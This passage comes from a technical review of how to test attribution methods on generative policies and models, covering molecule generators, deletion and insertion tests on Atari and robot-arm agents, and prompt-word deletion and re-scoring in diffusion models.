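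Next, they group the highest-scoring atoms into motifs, which are small connected parts of the molecule, and add its rings as further candidates. They edit the top motifs using six replacement rules, such as bromine for chlorine, and recompute the drug-likeness score. In their two examples, the score rises by 0.015 and 0.051.

These changes provide almost no information about the policy. The software computes QED from the edited molecule alone, so the same edit would give the same change with an untrained policy or no policy at all. The experiment tests how the reward responds to edits, and the policy affects only which motifs get edited. To show that the attributions pick out special motifs, the researchers would have to compare those motifs with random ones, which they leave for future work.

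The study does report that motifs with higher attributions tend to give larger changes, but the procedure alone could produce this tendency. A motif's score is the sum of its atoms' scores, so large motifs tend to rank higher, and they can also be edited in more places. Since the study reports only the best edit for each motif, having more possible edits tends to make the reported change larger.

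A S and colleagues never re-ran generation after a perturbation and no longer can, because the trained network's weights are lost. Its internal representations of 32,054 molecules survive. The researchers trained linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from these representations, then did the same with an untrained network of the same design. For drug-likeness, the probes explained 58.6% of the variance with the trained network and 58.1% with the untrained one. Training did not improve the score by more than 0.036 for any property.

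The trained policy generates high-reward molecules and the untrained one can't, so training changed something that the probes don't detect. A S and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call the control their most consequential result. They also found that removing single features from the representations usually hurt the targeted property 8 to 23 times as much as the others. That experiment again measures what a probe can decode, not which molecules the policy would generate.

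### A deletion test for the policy

An unconditional molecule generator has no prompt, but at every step its policy reads the partial molecule. A tester could perturb that input:

1. Generate molecules with the trained policy and store every partial molecule along the way.
2. Choose a step and attribute the log-probability of the action taken there to the motifs of the partial molecule.
3. Hide the highest-scoring motif from the policy and let it finish the molecule, for example 100 times.
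4. Compare the finished molecules with those from 100 runs in which nothing was hidden. The outcome could be the share with a QED above 0.8 or the share containing a particular ring.
5. Repeat the test with random motifs of the same size and with an untrained policy.

In step 3, the tester hides the motif from the policy's input but leaves it in the real molecule. Cutting it out of the molecule would make some reactions impossible, and the finished molecule would usually lack the motif whatever the policy had learned. The tester must also decide how long to hide the motif. Hiding it for one step tests a single decision, and the policy may make up for a poor choice once the motif is back in its input.

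*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports a test of this kind for policies that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Perturbing the location with the highest attribution changed the policy's decision in about 47% to 52% of steps. With random weights instead of trained ones, it changed the decision in 12% to 27% of steps, depending on the type of network.

This control shows that the effect depends on training, but not that the attribution picked the right location. An untrained policy may give all its options similar probabilities, leaving little for any perturbation to lower. Comparing the chosen locations with random ones would test whether the choice of location matters. In the same experiments, three attribution methods had nearly equal deletion scores but gave different accounts of what mattered, so the scores alone are not enough to choose between those accounts. The test also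 counts single decisions, not finished routes.

### What an agent does and what it achieves

According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually test an explanation of an agent by removing the features or moments marked as critical and measuring how much worse the agent performs. They can do this on recorded observations or while the agent acts, and the two versions measure different things.

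*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. Without the sign's direction, the car turns at random, so the probability of turning right falls from 1 to 0.5, but the expected reward remains 8. At the second junction, a wrong turn leads off the map, and the missing direction lowers the expected reward from 9 to 4. The first sign affects only the car's behaviour, like the perturbation that swapped the two routes to one molecule.

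### Replaying recorded observations

For agents, replaying stored observations is the equivalent of re-scoring. The tester damages a stored observation, records the agent's output for the action it originally took, and moves on to the next stored observation. Even if the agent would now choose a different action, that choice doesn't affect which observation comes next.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran insertion tests on 1,000 recorded screens from each of four video games. They started with a fully covered screen and uncovered about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, in the order given by a saliency map (a heat map of each pixel's importance).

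The agents estimate the future reward for each action, which depends on both how good the situation is and how good the action is. The researchers therefore measured both the full estimate and the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the alternatives. The table shows the average areas under the insertion curve for Pac-Man. Occlusion covers one patch of the screen at a time, and SARFA is designed to find pixels that matter specifically to the chosen action.

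| Output measured | Covering | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage | black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Full estimate | random colours | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage | random colours | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

When the test covered parts of the input with black, occlusion did best for the full estimate and SARFA did best for the advantage. When the test used random colours, both did worse than a random map. Both methods had used black patches to compute their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched them to grey patches and noise, the methods did well with random colours but fell to about the level of random maps with black. Maps therefore scored better when they were made with a perturbation similar to the test's.

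The full estimates in the table are divided by the estimate for the complete screen, so an area of 3.08 means that estimates for partly covered screens averaged about three times the original. The agent's outputs for such screens therefore seem unreliable. Some original estimates were also much smaller than others (around 1 instead of 50), and dividing by a small number exaggerates any change.

### Letting the perturbed agent act

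In a live test, the agent's new action changes the environment, which supplies the next observation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) ran such tests in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Saliency maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers changed this score while the agent played, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. They edited it through the game's software instead of painting over pixels, so the rest of the screen stayed intact.

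The agent did worse, usually because it died early, so the displayed score did matter. But the loss of reward was only weakly related to the change in saliency. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. Some of the loss may have occurred because the agent never saw a score that jumps about during training. Atrey and colleagues also reviewed 46 claims that earlier papers had based on saliency maps and found further experimental evidence for only three.

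Kim and Park (2026) adapt full deletion and insertion tests to a simulated robot arm in *IMPACT-VLA*. The arm's policy takes input from two cameras, the arm's position and a written instruction. They divide a successful run into three to six phases and treat each type of input in each phase as one feature. To remove a feature, they replace that input with an average one (or, for the instruction, an empty one) during the phase. They restart the task from the same position and let the policy respond to what it then observes.

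Their attribution is a Shapley value, the average change in the success rate from restoring a feature, taken over many orders of restoring the features. With five phases and four types of input, 128 orders take 2,688 runs per task. The table shows the results on 30 tasks after removing or keeping one to five features. The areas measure success lost or regained, so higher is better for both.

| Attribution | Deletion | Insertion |
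|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from new runs | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one feature at a time in new runs | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Measuring the immediate change in the action does worse on deletion than the methods that let the robot finish the task, but still far better than random. A test of single actions, which takes little compute, can therefore provide a first ranking. On insertion, measuring the immediate change scores slightly higher than removing one feature at a time, but both scores are close to zero. The low insertion scores show that the robot rarely succeeds with only a few of its inputs. Part of the Shapley values' lead is expected, because the method and the test both measure success in new runs.

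Kim and Park also compared the robot arm's path with its success at the task. They chose pairs of features where the later one seemed able to replace the earlier one. In 62.5% of these cases, the later feature helped preserve success after the earlier one was removed, but did not bring the arm back towards its original path. In control pairs, the path recovered half the time, but success recovered in only 18.8% of cases. Distance between paths is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the robot completed the task.

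A live test needs an environment that the tester can restart. For an agent that sends emails or places orders, this means a simulation. Without one, the tester can replay recorded observations, but should then report only the effect on individual actions. In a live test, the noise floor must also include the environment's randomness, so the tester should run the unperturbed agent several times from the same starting point.

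### Shared starting noise in diffusion models

To test a word in an image diffusion model's prompt, the tester generates one image from the full prompt and another from the prompt without that word, using the same starting noise for both. If the sampler also adds random noise at each step, the tester reuses that noise for the second image.

This works like shared-noise sampling in text, except that the draws always stay aligned because an image has a fixed number of positions. Deleting "bridge" may remove the bridge with one seed and leave it with another, so the tester needs to compare pairs of images from many seeds to estimate how often the outcome changes.

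### Removing a word at one stage

The tester can also delete a prompt word for only some of the denoising steps. In a made-up example, 90% of the images generated for "a red bridge" show a red bridge. Deleting "red" during the first half of the steps lowers that share to 30%, deleting it during the second half lowers it to 85%, and deleting it throughout lowers it to 10%. The early steps matter more, but the separate losses of 60 and 5 percentage points don't add up to the full loss of 80, because either half can partly make up for the word's absence in the other.

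Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, did a similar experiment on the image generator FLUX.1, using internal features instead of words. Suppressing cat-related features during the early steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them late removed it from none of 36. Annotators compared images made from the same seed without knowing what had been done to them.

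*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) reports a matching pattern: the contribution that passes through the prompt's tokens shrinks at later steps. By then, the half-finished image already contains much of what the prompt specified. Deleting a word only at a late step therefore has the same problem as re-scoring the end of a text with its beginning in place.

The same caution applies to diffusion language models. Aswal and Hudelot compare the model's internal activations with and without the prompt while holding the partly generated text fixed. This measures the prompt's direct influence at one step but leaves out its earlier influence on that text.

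*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) isolates one stage of image generation in a retraining test. Generation takes 1,000 steps, numbered in descending order, and the retrained model is used only between steps 400 and 300. The original model performs the other steps, so any change must come from that stage.

### Re-scoring a finished image

A diffusion model doesn't directly provide the probability of an image, but a tester can estimate how much a word changes it. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, add random noise to a finished image and have the model predict that noise with and without the word. For a complete prompt y and a prompt y′ without the word,

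log p(x | y) − log p(x | y′) = ½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂(x_α, y′)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_α, y)‖² ] dα

Here ε is the added noise, x_α is the image at noise level α, ε̂ is the model's prediction of the noise and E is the average over random noise. If the word helps the model separate the image from the noise, the error is smaller with the complete prompt and the result is positive. The formula is approximate for real models because it assumes a perfect noise predictor.

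Re-scoring a text takes one run of the model, but this integral requires predictions at many noise levels. With 100 levels and one noise sample at each, comparing two prompts takes 200 runs, as many as generating two images in 100 steps each. Kong and colleagues generally prefer a less noisy estimate, which measures the squared distance between the two predictions. This distance is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supports the image or opposes it.

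To check these scores, they ran a deterministic sampler in reverse on a real photograph to find the matching starting noise, then generated the image again with one word omitted from the prompt. The scores predicted the overall change in the image much better than attention maps did. Low scores went with small changes. In a picture of a woman in a hospital, for example, "bed" had a low score and omitting it had no effect, presumably because the rest of the prompt already implied a bed. High scores were harder to interpret because omitting one word sometimes altered the whole image, and in those cases neither the scores nor the attention maps predicted well which pixels would change.

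If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the tester can instead re-score the stored series of half-finished images. Each new image comes from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the prompt. If the means are μ and μ′ for the two prompts and the standard deviation is σ for both, the divergence at that step is

KL = ‖μ − μ′‖² / (2σ²)

Summing over the steps and averaging over runs with the complete prompt gives the divergence between whole denoising paths. Different paths can end in the same image, just as two routes can lead to the same molecule, so the divergence can be large even when the finished images have hardly changed. With a deterministic sampler, σ is zero and the divergence is infinite whenever the predictions differ. Kong and colleagues' method avoids both problems because it adds its own noise to the finished image and doesn't use the path that produced it.
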